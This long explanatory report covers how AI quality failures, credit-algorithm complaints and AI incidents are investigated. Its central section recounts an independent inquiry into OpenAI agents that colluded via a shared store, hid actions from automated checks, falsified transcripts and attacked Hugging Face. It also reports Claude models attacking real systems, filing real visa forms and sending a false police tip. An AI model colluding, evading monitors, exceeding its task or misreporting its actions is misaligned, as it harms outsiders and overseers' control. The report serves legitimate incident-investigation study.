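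Anthropic's benchmarks, safety tests and small trial releases all missed the decline. The company blames noisy evaluations and says Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Noise can hide a fault of this size. As a rough illustration, if a model normally answers 80% of a benchmark's questions correctly and a fault halves that rate for 0.8% of requests, the overall score falls by only 0.32 points, to 79.68%. On a test with 1,000 questions, chance alone typically moves the score by about 1.3 points.

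The bug that removed tokens was the hardest to reproduce. Before choosing a token, Anthropic's software discards very unlikely candidates. To do this, it sorts the candidates by probability across several chips. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so different steps could rank different tokens first. Engineers had worked around this in December 2024. In August they corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, which had been hiding another bug. A fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only with certain batch sizes and model configurations.

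Whether the bug appeared also depended on which operations ran before and after it, and on whether debugging tools were switched on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the update there anyway. The reversal was enough to protect users from then on, but it didn't establish whether the bug had affected Sonnet 4 at all. The company's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that Opus 3 was added to the affected models only on 12 September.

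Privacy rules also slowed the investigation. Anthropic limits how and when its engineers can read users' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback, so engineers often couldn't look at the bad answers they needed to reproduce. Anthropic promised tools for investigating feedback without weakening users' privacy, as well as more sensitive tests that run continuously on the live service.

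All of this is the company's own account. Its admissions are fairly credible because they are embarrassing and technically detailed. Readers have less reason to trust its statement that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, which outsiders cannot check from the postmortem.

### Later complaints about coding agents

In October 2025, OpenAI investigated its programming agent, Codex, after public complaints of declining performance that the company's usage and main product metrics did not support. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team found several small causes but no single large one. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a token-selection bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Codex also did worse after repeatedly summarising a long conversation to free up space, and a growing share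 of sessions used that feature, so part of the apparent decline may have come from changes in how people used the product.

The Codex team dealt with the shortage of evidence by improving its feedback command. Engineers could then trace a reported conversation through every system that had handled it, down to the hardware that ran the model. Because users chose which conversations to report, the team could examine bad answers without searching everyone's chats.

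Anthropic faced another wave of complaints in spring 2026, this time about Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to changes in the product around the model:

| Change | Period in 2026 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Shorter waits, but less capable answers |
| Bug in clearing old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetful and repetitive behaviour |
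| Instruction to keep messages short | 16 to 20 April | A 3% drop on one test |

Anthropic deliberately lowered Claude Code's reasoning effort to medium and told users in a message inside the product. Its tests had shown slightly weaker results at that setting, so users who found Claude Code less intelligent were noticing a real change, even though the model's weights were the same.

The second change was supposed to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, the software cleared it again at every later turn, so Claude kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. Staff couldn't reproduce the bug at first because of two unrelated experiments, one of which hid it in most sessions even when staff tested the public version. Finding the cause took more than a week. When Anthropic later tested two of its models on the faulty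 code and the related code it depended on, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 didn't.

The instruction to keep messages short had passed several weeks of testing. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the hidden instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, which revealed the 3% drop. They needed repeated measurements for this, but not identical outputs. Batch-invariant kernels wouldn't have prevented any of the three problems, because all three changed the model's input or settings.

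Simon Willison concluded in a 2026 blog entry on the update that the complaints were "grounded in real problems". Anthropic's evaluations had initially missed those problems, as they had in 2025, and the company said specific examples from users helped it find them. It now promises broad tests for every change to Claude Code's hidden instructions, slower releases, and more staff on the exact version that customers use. OpenAI had moved all its staff to the customers' setup during the Codex investigation six months earlier.

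### The Apple Card inquiry

In November 2019, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that the Apple Card, a credit card from Apple and Goldman Sachs, had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit. The couple filed joint tax returns. A co-founder of Apple reported a similar difference between his limit and his wife's. Goldman Sachs, which made the credit decisions, looked at the files again and raised both women's limits within days, but by then the complaints had set off a public debate about sex discrimination by algorithms.

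The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) explains how the regulator examined the complaints. The department reviewed several thousand pages of records, interviewed applicants who had complained, and met with both companies. It also analysed the bank's data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants, from the card's launch in August 2019 until the first complaints.

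The department looked for two kinds of unlawful discrimination. Disparate treatment means deliberately using a forbidden characteristic such as sex. Disparate impact means applying a policy that looks neutral but leads to unequal outcomes for a protected group. To test for disparate impact, the department used regression analysis, which estimates how much of a difference remains after accounting for other factors. A simple version for credit limits would be:

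limit = *a* + *b*₁ × income + *b*₂ × credit score + … + *c* × woman

Here "woman" is 1 for women and 0 for men, so *c* is the difference in limits between women and men who are otherwise alike. If women's limits were $2,000 lower on average but *c* were −$50, the other factors would explain nearly all of the gap.

The department found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and found no evidence of either kind of discrimination. It did not publish the factors in its regression or the size of any remaining difference, so readers have to rely on the department's judgment, though not on the bank's.

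The department also had the bank explain the decision behind every complaint. The bank's reasons, such as income, debts and missed payments, were lawful and appeared consistent with its policy. Many couples believed that sharing their finances entitled them to equal terms, but the partners' credit records differed. In some couples, only one partner was named on the mortgage.

The department still criticised the companies for poor customer service and a lack of transparency. New customers had to wait six months to appeal against their terms. The law required reasons only for a refusal, so someone with a surprisingly low credit limit might get no explanation. The department also said the bank had been under pressure to launch by a set date and was unprepared for applicants to be surprised by their terms. Goldman Sachs dropped the waiting period, and the card's website now explains which data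 affects the terms.

The department found that the bank broke no lending law, but access to credit can still be unequal. It warned that income and credit history can reflect past discrimination, so a lawful model that uses them can reproduce that discrimination.

### Why a credit model is easier to re-examine than a chatbot

The Apple Card report does not mention rerunning the bank's model. The department could do without a rerun largely because credit decisions are easy to compare. Every applicant supplies the same kinds of facts, and the result is either a refusal or an approval with a limit and an interest rate. If the bank has saved the applicant's data and the version of the model it used, a reviewer can also recalculate a decision and then change a single fact to see what difference it makes.

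A chatbot's conversations are much less uniform. Before the complaints officer could run a regression on the refund assistant's decisions, someone would have to record the same facts from each conversation, such as the parcel's value, how many days late it was and whether the assistant refused, and decide how to treat customers who gave up halfway through. These choices can affect the result, so a second reviewer should make them independently.

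Even a stable credit model needs good records, since an applicant's credit score can change frequently as they borrow and repay.

### What a person can demand in the European Union

The Apple Card complainants got their explanations through a regulator. People in the EU can ask a company directly for an explanation when it makes an important decision about them entirely by automated means. This right comes from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and the Court of Justice of the European Union clarified its scope in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

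A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment, and the company objected that this was a trade secret. An Austrian court ruled in CK's favour in 2019, but the company supplied nothing further, and CK had to go to court again to enforce the decision.

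The Court of Justice held that a person has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The company must make the explanation concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough. The Court suggested that the company could meet this requirement by telling the person how far different data would have changed the result.

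The ruling also limits the use of trade secrets as a defence. A company that believes an explanation would reveal its secrets or other people's data must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria's general rule against access in such cases was therefore incompatible with EU law.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to an explanation that also covers decisions people help make. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 86*, requires the deployer to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies to nearly all the high-risk uses in Annex III, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. A job applicant screened out by an AI system could therefore normally ask for an explanation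 under Article 86, but the customer with the late parcel probably couldn't.

According to a commentary published by AlgoSoc, Article 86 of the EU AI Act is likely to have limited practical effect because it covers only high-risk systems and overlaps with the GDPR. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations under Article 86 must be good enough for people to challenge a decision.

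It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The amended timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Article 86 falls outside them, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But Section 1 contains the rules that classify systems as high-risk, and a company could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until those rules apply to Annex III systems on 2 December 2027. If that argument fails, people can demand explanations sixteen months before companies have to keep the logs needed to support those explanations.

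### Testing an explanation without a rerun

A person can sometimes disprove an explanation without running the system again. The information that Dun & Bradstreet gave CK suggested very good credit, but the operator had refused CK a €10 contract because of the actual assessment. The Vienna court saw this contradiction as a clear sign that the information was wrong.

Confirming an explanation requires more information. The court's expert thought that CK should receive the data used, the formula, the value she got for each factor and the ranges of data that lead to the same value. If the score was simple, she could then calculate it herself. For example, if the formula gave her 20 points for age, 15 for address and 30 for payment history, and the company approved anyone with at least 60, her total of 65 would be inconsistent with a refusal.

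But a dishonest company could invent a formula that fits one person's result. The expert therefore also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after CK's assessment, all calculated by the same rule. An invented formula would have to fit those too. This check doesn't require rerunning the system, but it does require other people's data. The Court of Justice didn't grant CK such a list. Where the information would reveal other people's data, the company must give it to an authority or court, which can then do the comparison.

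The Court suggested telling people how different data would have changed the result, which is easy to understand but harder to verify. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that it would have approved the loan if their income had been €1,800 instead of €1,500. To test this, someone has to run the model with the higher income or find another applicant who differed only in income. With a language model, the test would again take many runs at each income.

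### Why claimants fail to obtain evidence

Someone who sues over harm often has to prove how a system works without having access to it. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) examines court cases about AI and other automated systems and concludes that many claims end before a court considers their merits, because claimants face a "Catch-22". A court won't order disclosure until the claimant shows why the evidence matters, and the claimant often can't show this without the evidence. The paper uses selected cases to show how this happens and doesn't measure how often it does.

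Cen and colleagues describe six grounds on which companies and public bodies resist disclosure:

| Ground for refusing | Example | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| A general description is enough | A California court denied a defendant the source code of TrueAllele, a DNA-matching program | Many different programs can fit the same description |
| Existing studies are enough | The same court relied on studies of TrueAllele | The developer, who had a financial interest, had written most of them |
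| People made the decision | Canada described its immigration tool Chinook as a way of displaying information | The display can influence what an officer decides |
| The information is a trade secret | Meta withheld details of the training data for Llama 2 | Limited access could protect the secret |
| Disclosure would harm users' privacy | OpenAI resisted handing over ChatGPT logs | OpenAI has itself used such data for training |
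| Disclosure is too much work | Meta's raw training data was far larger than the data it used | The company knows its own data best |

A New Jersey court later granted access to TrueAllele's source code. The defence could point to FST, a similar program whose code outsiders had already audited. The auditors had found that FST ignored some of the less informative DNA evidence, an undocumented step that turned out to overstate the likelihood of guilt. Without this evidence about another program, the defendant would not have escaped the Catch-22.

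Claimants can also choose a claim that depends less on how the system works internally. Patients' families sued the insurer UnitedHealth over a tool that predicts how much care people need after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth replied that the tool only guided physicians. But it had promised in its policies that physicians would make the decisions, so the families could pursue a claim for breach of contract if the tool had in effect made those decisions instead.

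Access can be of limited use even when a company grants it. In the New York Times case against OpenAI, the company let the publishers search its training data on two of its virtual machines. After the publishers had spent more than 150 hours searching, their programs and results on one machine were gone, and each side blamed the other. The publishers then asked OpenAI to admit or deny particular uses of their articles, and OpenAI objected that this came to nearly 500 million requests. The parties eventually agreed to search for web addresses and matching sequences of six words, which can miss paraphrased articles.

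Cen and colleagues list seven resources that companies usually have and claimants lack: models, data, documentation, logs, expertise, computing power and technical infrastructure. One can often substitute for another. For example, a company that won't reveal its source code might let the claimant's expert test the system under supervision.

One proposed test for courts has three parts. First, the court asks whether the claimant could prove the claim with the company's level of access but can't with their own. If so, the court divides the benefit of the requested access (what the claimant would have to spend to recreate it) by the risk (the company's expected loss from granting it). This ratio must be at least as high as the ratio for the minimum access needed to reproduce the alleged wrong. Finally, the company may offer an alternative that is equally useful as evidence and doesn't lower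 the ratio, or it may refuse access and let the court draw conclusions against it.

The test guarantees claimants some access, but its measure of benefit, the cost of recreating the evidence, is questionable because evidence can be expensive to recreate without proving much. Suppose the minimum access would cost $2 million to recreate and carries an expected loss of $1 million, a ratio of 2. Access to all the training data might cost $50 million to recreate, with an expected loss of $20 million, a ratio of 2.5. The larger request would pass, even if the smaller one would prove the claim just as well. The company couldn't offer the minimum access as an alternative, because that would lower the ratio. The court would also need an estimate of the expected loss, and the company that wants to withhold the evidence is usually best placed to supply it.

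## An outside investigation of a serious incident: OpenAI and Hugging Face

People who sue over an AI system often have to fight the company for evidence. After a serious incident in July 2026, OpenAI instead let outside researchers examine evidence on its premises while its own staff were still investigating. But OpenAI limited what the researchers could do, and they couldn't run the model behind most of what happened.

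The incident began during ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents for the test and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found they could leave messages in a shared software store and used it to look for ways to cheat. From 11 July, about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and reached its servers and some private data before Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions, and that OpenAI took at least a week from the first problematic behaviour to realise its models were responsible.

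Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the incident. They published their findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's report. They hadn't seen OpenAI's report beforehand, and checking its claims was not part of their task.

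### Seven questions and three visits

The agreement of 29 July limited the investigation to seven questions. The investigators call their answers preliminary.

| Question | Answer in brief |
|---|---|
| Which models took part, and did OpenAI intend to release them? | About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model not intended for release, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public |
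| What instructions did the agents have? | To break into a target program through one specified weakness only |
| What happened, and in what order? | Agents began exchanging messages on 8 July, found Hugging Face credentials on 10 July and broke in on 11 July |
| What was the agents' reasoning? | Most wanted clues about how the scoring worked, and joined in although they recognised that the attack was outside their task |
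| Did they try to conceal their actions? | Yes, but mostly from automated checks, and only rarely from people |
| Did they work together? | Yes, on shared projects with dozens or hundreds of agents |
| Did the test itself contribute? | Yes. Its authors estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be broken in the intended way, which pushed agents towards cheating |

OpenAI added the last question. It also set the dates, from 26 June, when it says a model first gained administrator access to the software store, to 13 July, when the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place. But nearly all the evidence came from 7 July or later.

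OpenAI first planned a single two-day visit and then invited the investigators back twice, so they spent six days on site. METR took no payment but accepted free credits for running OpenAI's models.

OpenAI could redact any information that wasn't already public, though the investigators could always describe the general scope and terms. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions they point out in the text. One of those covers how OpenAI trained and used the internal model. The private version of the report had more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, which paraphrases some of the others. The redaction was still far lighter than that of METR's later assessment of research speed at Anthropic, which lost most of its best evidence.

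The agreement ruled out several matters that a reader would probably want to know about:

- the unauthorised message boards that agents had been using during training since May
- the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own systems, which continued after 13 July
- any attacks on other companies that weren't a step towards Hugging Face
- how well OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation and planned fixes worked
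- how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

### The messages and transcripts

The investigators had two main sources. The first was a copy of the software store, which OpenAI made on 20 July. It contained about 20 million files and folders, of which about 1.2 million began with the letters that agents used to mark their messages. Most of these were fragments of larger files. After joining the fragments, the investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files. They checked the other 18.8 million entries with an OpenAI researcher and found nothing that looked like deliberate communication.

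The second source was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Many were millions of tokens long. The investigators could match a message on the board to the agent that wrote it and the agents that read it, and see how each reader responded.

They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They had no direct access to OpenAI's systems, so they had to ask for any further data. They estimate that their analysis used about $400,000 of credits.

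These sources changed the account of why the agents attacked. In July, The Decoder had reported that the goal was to steal solutions to the test. The transcripts suggest that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scoring program worked. They expected it to check their transcripts and reject any answer obtained in the wrong way, and they were trying to pass that check. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include one. Hugging Face's own logs could show what the agents did to its servers, but not this motive.

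### How the transcript set grew

OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts on the first visit and about 200 more later. It had selected these roughly 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web addresses. The investigators wrote in their first draft that they couldn't draw confident conclusions, partly because they didn't know how much was missing.

On the second visit, they measured how much was missing:

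1. They picked 100 messages at random from the board.
2. They used the surrounding context to decide which messages concerned the attack, and found 15.
3. They searched the transcripts for the agents that had written those 15, and found only 3.

This suggested that the set contained about a fifth of the relevant activity, but with only 15 messages, the true share could plausibly have been anywhere from 4% to 48%. OpenAI searched for the same 15 more thoroughly and found 6. It then repeated the test on about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack, found a quarter of them, and estimated the true share at roughly 30% after allowing for matches it had missed. Both sides agreed that most of the activity was missing from the set.

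For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set. The selection rule was much simpler this time and covered any ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that contained the name of the message board. The investigators again sampled 100 messages, but now tried to trace all of them, whatever their subject. They traced 93 messages to the exact actions that produced them. For 6 others, they could identify the agent but not the action, and they couldn't trace the remaining message.

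The investigators concluded that agents in the new set had produced well over 95% of the activity on the board. The sample alone doesn't quite establish this, because 99 successes in 100 are compatible with a true share as low as 94.5%, but it does rule out a gap like the earlier one. They also estimated that the transcripts recorded a little over 90% of the activity, since parts of many transcripts were missing.

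The test measures coverage of only this one message board. Agents also exchanged messages elsewhere, though OpenAI estimates that the copied board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages they sent through the software store. Agents might also have altered the board before OpenAI copied it, since they had administrator rights on the system that ran it by 19 July, the day before the copy was made. The investigators thought this unlikely, but they had no transcripts from those last days. A tamper-evident log outside the agents' reach would have made any such changes detectable.

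The larger set let the investigators reconstruct the order of events and follow projects that involved hundreds of agents. After the second visit, they had still been very unsure how sophisticated the cooperation was. If they had stopped there, their account would have been based on less than a third of the relevant activity, selected by the company under investigation.

### What they could not reproduce

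About 95% of the agents ran on an internal model that OpenAI calls HPIM, short for "highly-persistent internal model". After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model and blocked access to it, even for its own researchers. The investigators therefore couldn't prompt it.

Nobody could have repeated the whole incident exactly, even with HPIM. Each agent's actions depended on when messages arrived from hundreds of other agents, and on live servers at Hugging Face that have changed since. But the investigators could have replayed single decisions, for example to see whether agents would still join the attack if reminded that Hugging Face was a real company outside the test.

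The records contain something close to repeated runs. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% quickly joined the attack. The rate was this high across hundreds of runs, mostly of one model, so the attack wasn't the work of a few unusual runs. But the runs weren't independent, because the agents read one another's messages and passed on assignments. The records also can't show how many agents would have joined under different instructions. OpenAI encrypted HPIM instead of deleting it, so a later investigation could in principle still find out.

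The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct them with the time and computing power available, so the investigators estimated them. They looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time, for example in a response from a web server, and spaced the actions between those moments evenly. If an agent saw 14:00 at action 100 and 14:10 at action 120, they would place action 105 at 14:02:30.

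To test the method, they hid known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. In about 139,000 trials, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of estimates fell within five minutes of the true time. The worst was about nine hours off. The trials came disproportionately from stretches where known times were close together, so errors elsewhere could be larger. The estimates are accurate enough for an hour-by-hour history of the attack, but they can't always be used to tell which of two agents made a discovery first.

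Some activity was lost altogether. The test environment occasionally reset an agent to an earlier state, which erased its recent actions from its transcript and memory but left its messages on the board. One agent found messages it had written but had no record of sending. Other transcripts ended early. Agents had also falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, though as far as the investigators could tell, all the falsifications were small in scale.

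How the incident ended is also unclear. Around 01:30 on 12 July, many agents stopped at once, including all those identified in the analysis as leading the attack. The investigators suspect that an outside process shut them down, but didn't identify it.

### Relying on AI to read the evidence

Three people couldn't have read this material in six days. If the average transcript had 3 million tokens, or about 2.25 million words, someone reading 250 words a minute would need 150 hours to read each one. Reading all 1,300 would take one person about a century of full-time work.

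The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model that had also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. In each of twelve sweeps, Sol searched every transcript for one kind of behaviour, such as attempts to deceive people, then listed relevant passages and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other Sol agents studied the highest-rated passages, along with some random ones, and wrote summaries. The resulting analysis came to well over a thousand pages. The investigators read some of the passages themselves, but they had to accept much of the analysis without checking it, and they had no time to use much of the material from three of the sweeps.

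Wijk and colleagues give three reasons to be cautious about this work. The first is that the analyst agents made errors. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The sweep for agents that had considered alerting a person returned ten passages, of which only three to six were real examples. People can remove false hits by reading them, but they can't easily find what a sweep has missed. The finding that no agent tried to alert anyone is therefore less certain than the count of messages on the board, which came from simple text searches.

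The second reason is that Sol was biased and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had proposed a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project under a harmless-sounding description. Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second Sol agent to look again, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change.

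Finally, Sol might have misled the investigators on purpose. It had cooperated with other agents in the incident on work it recognised as unwanted, and reading about that cooperation might have made it more inclined to protect those agents. The investigators noticed no lies but weren't confident they would have caught one. *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (Perrigo, 2026) also reports their warning that depending on AI could weaken the investigation.

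The investigators believe that a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors. They also say that the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time they had without AI. Both points are fair, but neither shows that a participant in the incident had to do the reading. OpenAI could have run another developer's open model on its own computers, which would have kept the confidential transcripts within the company. Even if that model was a weaker analyst, the investigators could have used its disagreements with Sol to decide which passages to read themselves.

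### What METR had asked for

On 28 July, one day before the agreement with OpenAI, METR published a framework for investigating such incidents. Under the framework, AI companies would routinely log these incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least closely reviewing the work. METR had documented 44 cases in a report two months earlier in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions, so it had reason to expect more incidents.

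According to The Decoder, the framework has two parts. The first is to establish what happened, including which models were involved, which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether they deceived people or colluded. It also covers whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. The second is to look for the cause in training, for example by checking whether particular reinforcement learning runs had rewarded similar behaviour, and to assess whether the developer's planned fixes would remove that cause.

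Outside investigators would need to run all the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. They would also need complete transcripts or the original test environments, interviews with staff, and a way to search the training data for earlier examples. The most thorough investigations would include retraining a model without the suspect data.

OpenAI agreed to seven questions. Six resemble questions in the framework, but almost all of those belong to its first part. The investigators received nearly complete transcripts and interviewed staff, but they couldn't run the main model, and looking for a cause in training was out of scope. METR had said that a full investigation could take weeks or months and that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. By METR's own standard, the work at OpenAI was a first investigation that should lead to a second.

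### Objections to the terms

Critics replied that the team was too small and its scope too narrow. They objected most to the dates the investigation covered. Agents had used unauthorised message boards since May, but the investigators saw only one transcript from the part of the agreed period before 6 July. In it, an agent comes across a message board that others had already set up. OpenAI replaced the software store on 6 July, which it says erased those messages. The report can therefore explain how this particular board arose, but not how agents first came to use message boards. One critic argued that the investigators should have asked to include the earlier period and withdrawn if OpenAI refused.

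Other critics questioned whether the investigation was independent. OpenAI chose the dates, supplied the data and the credits, could redact the text, and could decline to invite the same people next time. It could also take credit for outside scrutiny that it had largely controlled. These critics wanted something closer to an official plane crash investigation, in which the investigators decide what to examine and publish.

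The investigators acknowledge that they were under pressure. They write that METR's work depends on good relationships with companies, and that a harsh experience for OpenAI might discourage other developers from inviting outside investigators. These considerations affected their judgment calls while they drafted, edited and negotiated redactions. They still stand by their conclusions, and they praise OpenAI for involving outsiders early and sharing more data when asked.

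The investigators also accepted some limits to save time. On 3 August, they proposed a broader set of data but offered to continue with what they had, as long as they could describe the gaps. OpenAI accepted the offer because collecting more would have taken too long. After the second draft stated that most of the activity was missing, OpenAI collected a nearly complete set within about a week. Being allowed to publish the gap may have helped the investigators more than their original request did.

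There is little sign that OpenAI suppressed bad news within the agreed scope. The outside investigators' report describes hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacking another company, and a test with many impossible tasks that encouraged them to cheat. Readers learned much more from this investigation than from OpenAI's own report. Mowshowitz, comparing the two in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), was disappointed by OpenAI's report, which left the most important open questions mostly unanswered and contained little reflection on the company's decisions or safety culture.

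OpenAI had more influence over what the investigators examined than over what they concluded. Its decision-making and safety culture were also outside the investigators' remit, so their report couldn't supply the missing information about either. Their reasons justify accepting these terms when the alternative is no access, but not treating such terms as sufficient. As long as access is voluntary, whether through invitation or contract, the next company can offer less. Legal duties to report incidents could reduce the dependence on voluntary access.

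### The investigation at Anthropic

METR has since agreed to investigate four incidents at Anthropic, on broader terms. Anthropic disclosed the first three on 30 July, after reviewing 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests. Claude models had attacked real systems during exercises that were supposed to be simulations. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

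Anthropic's later assessment adds that staff discovered the fourth incident while preparing for METR's investigation. As they assembled transcripts in August, they noticed a group that the first review had missed, and one of those runs had also attacked outsiders. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious.

| METR's framework | OpenAI | Anthropic |
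|---|---|---|
| Run the models involved | Only GPT-5.6 Sol, about 5% of the agents | Not mentioned in Anthropic's outline of the terms |
| Complete transcripts | Nearly complete for 7 to 13 July | Includes transcripts from outside the dates of the incidents |
| Interviews | Nine researchers | Staff may share confidential information |
| Causes in training | Out of scope | Not mentioned in the outline |
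| Weeks or months | Six days on the premises | Eight weeks, which both sides can agree to extend |

Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR considers necessary. In October, Anthropic announced a separate arrangement that gives a METR team access similar to an employee's. It said at the same time that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

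Anthropic still had the models from its incidents, so its own researchers could restart them from points within the original transcripts, change the evidence in front of them and see whether they acted differently. The investigators at OpenAI couldn't do this. The results overturned part of Anthropic's first account. In July, the company had called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models repeatedly wrote that they were in a simulation. But when researchers made it clearer to Claude Mythos 5 that its surroundings were real, it acknowledged more often that it might do harm and carried on much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now concludes that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing the task, and regrets having relied so heavily on what the model said it believed.

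Another model had stopped its attack after recognising that the target was real. When researchers restarted it from earlier points, it continued the attack in most runs, so it may have stopped the first time by chance. Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, attacked much less often once the researchers added signs that nobody had authorised the attack.

These results are a reason for caution about the OpenAI investigation, because the investigators had to infer motives largely from what the agents wrote. The agents' reasoning about the scoring program fits their actions well, and the same explanation appears in many transcripts, but nobody has tested that explanation by changing the evidence and running HPIM again.

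Anthropic had the same problem that METR's team had with Sol. It tested a new AI monitor on the old transcripts and found that the monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated.

The company searched its training data for a cause and found no single one. Biased reasoning appeared in transcripts from reinforcement learning, but it didn't become more common as training went on, which suggests that training hadn't directly rewarded it. Adding more alignment exercises to training reduced the biased reasoning.

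All of this is Anthropic's analysis of its own models, although the company published the full Mythos 5 transcript so that others can check part of it. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published its findings on the four incidents.

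## How to organise an after-the-fact review

OpenAI and Anthropic each negotiated the terms of an outside investigation after their incidents, when they had the most to lose from it. An organisation that plans the stages of a review in advance has fewer of these decisions to make under pressure.

Four proposals from late 2026 cover parts of this work. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief by Zaheed Kara, makes seven recommendations to lawmakers. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) criticises American state laws for requiring incident reports without specifying what investigation should follow or what evidence developers must keep. In October, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which lists ten voluntary practices for organisations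 that train or test highly capable agents, which the agencies call "super intelligence". In November, the research group Epoch AI proposed three minimum standards for companies that test AI agents, after a testing company's agents tried to break into its website.

These proposals mostly concern advanced AI, but reviewing a complaint about an ordinary product requires the same decisions. The table lists those decisions in order, with a suggested decision-maker for each.

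| Stage | Decision | Who should make it |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Does this need a review, and how thorough a one? | The operator, using thresholds it set beforehand, or a regulator |
| Preservation | What must nobody delete or change? | The operator's records staff, the same day |
| Mandate | Who investigates which questions and dates? | Someone outside the team that runs the system, or a regulator if the harm is serious |
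| Access | What may the reviewers see and run? | The operator and reviewers, with a neutral person to settle disputes |
| Reconstruction | What happened, and in what order? | The reviewers |
| Reproduction | Is a rerun possible, safe and worth the cost? | The reviewers, though the operator may object on safety grounds |
| Changed conditions | Which explanations need a test? | The reviewers |
| Cause | Which explanations does the evidence support? | The reviewers |
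| Remedy | What must change, and who is owed something? | The operator, with someone else checking the result |
| Reply | What did the draft get wrong or leave out? | The complainant |
| Publication | What can readers see? | The reviewers, within limits agreed at the start |

### When to open a review

The three agencies define a "control incident" as an event in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise human oversight or the limits its operator set on the task. It counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. A near-miss is an event that didn't become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one. If an attacker hid instructions in a webpage and the agent followed them, the agencies don't treat the agent as the primary cause.

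*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case that seems to fit the definition. Anthropic had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there between May and August. The department processed none of them.

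A threshold is useful only if someone notices that an event has crossed it. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October, and the police criticised the delay. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery would have allowed most of that delay, so an operator also needs a channel for outsiders to report incidents. The federal practices include such a channel for affected third parties.

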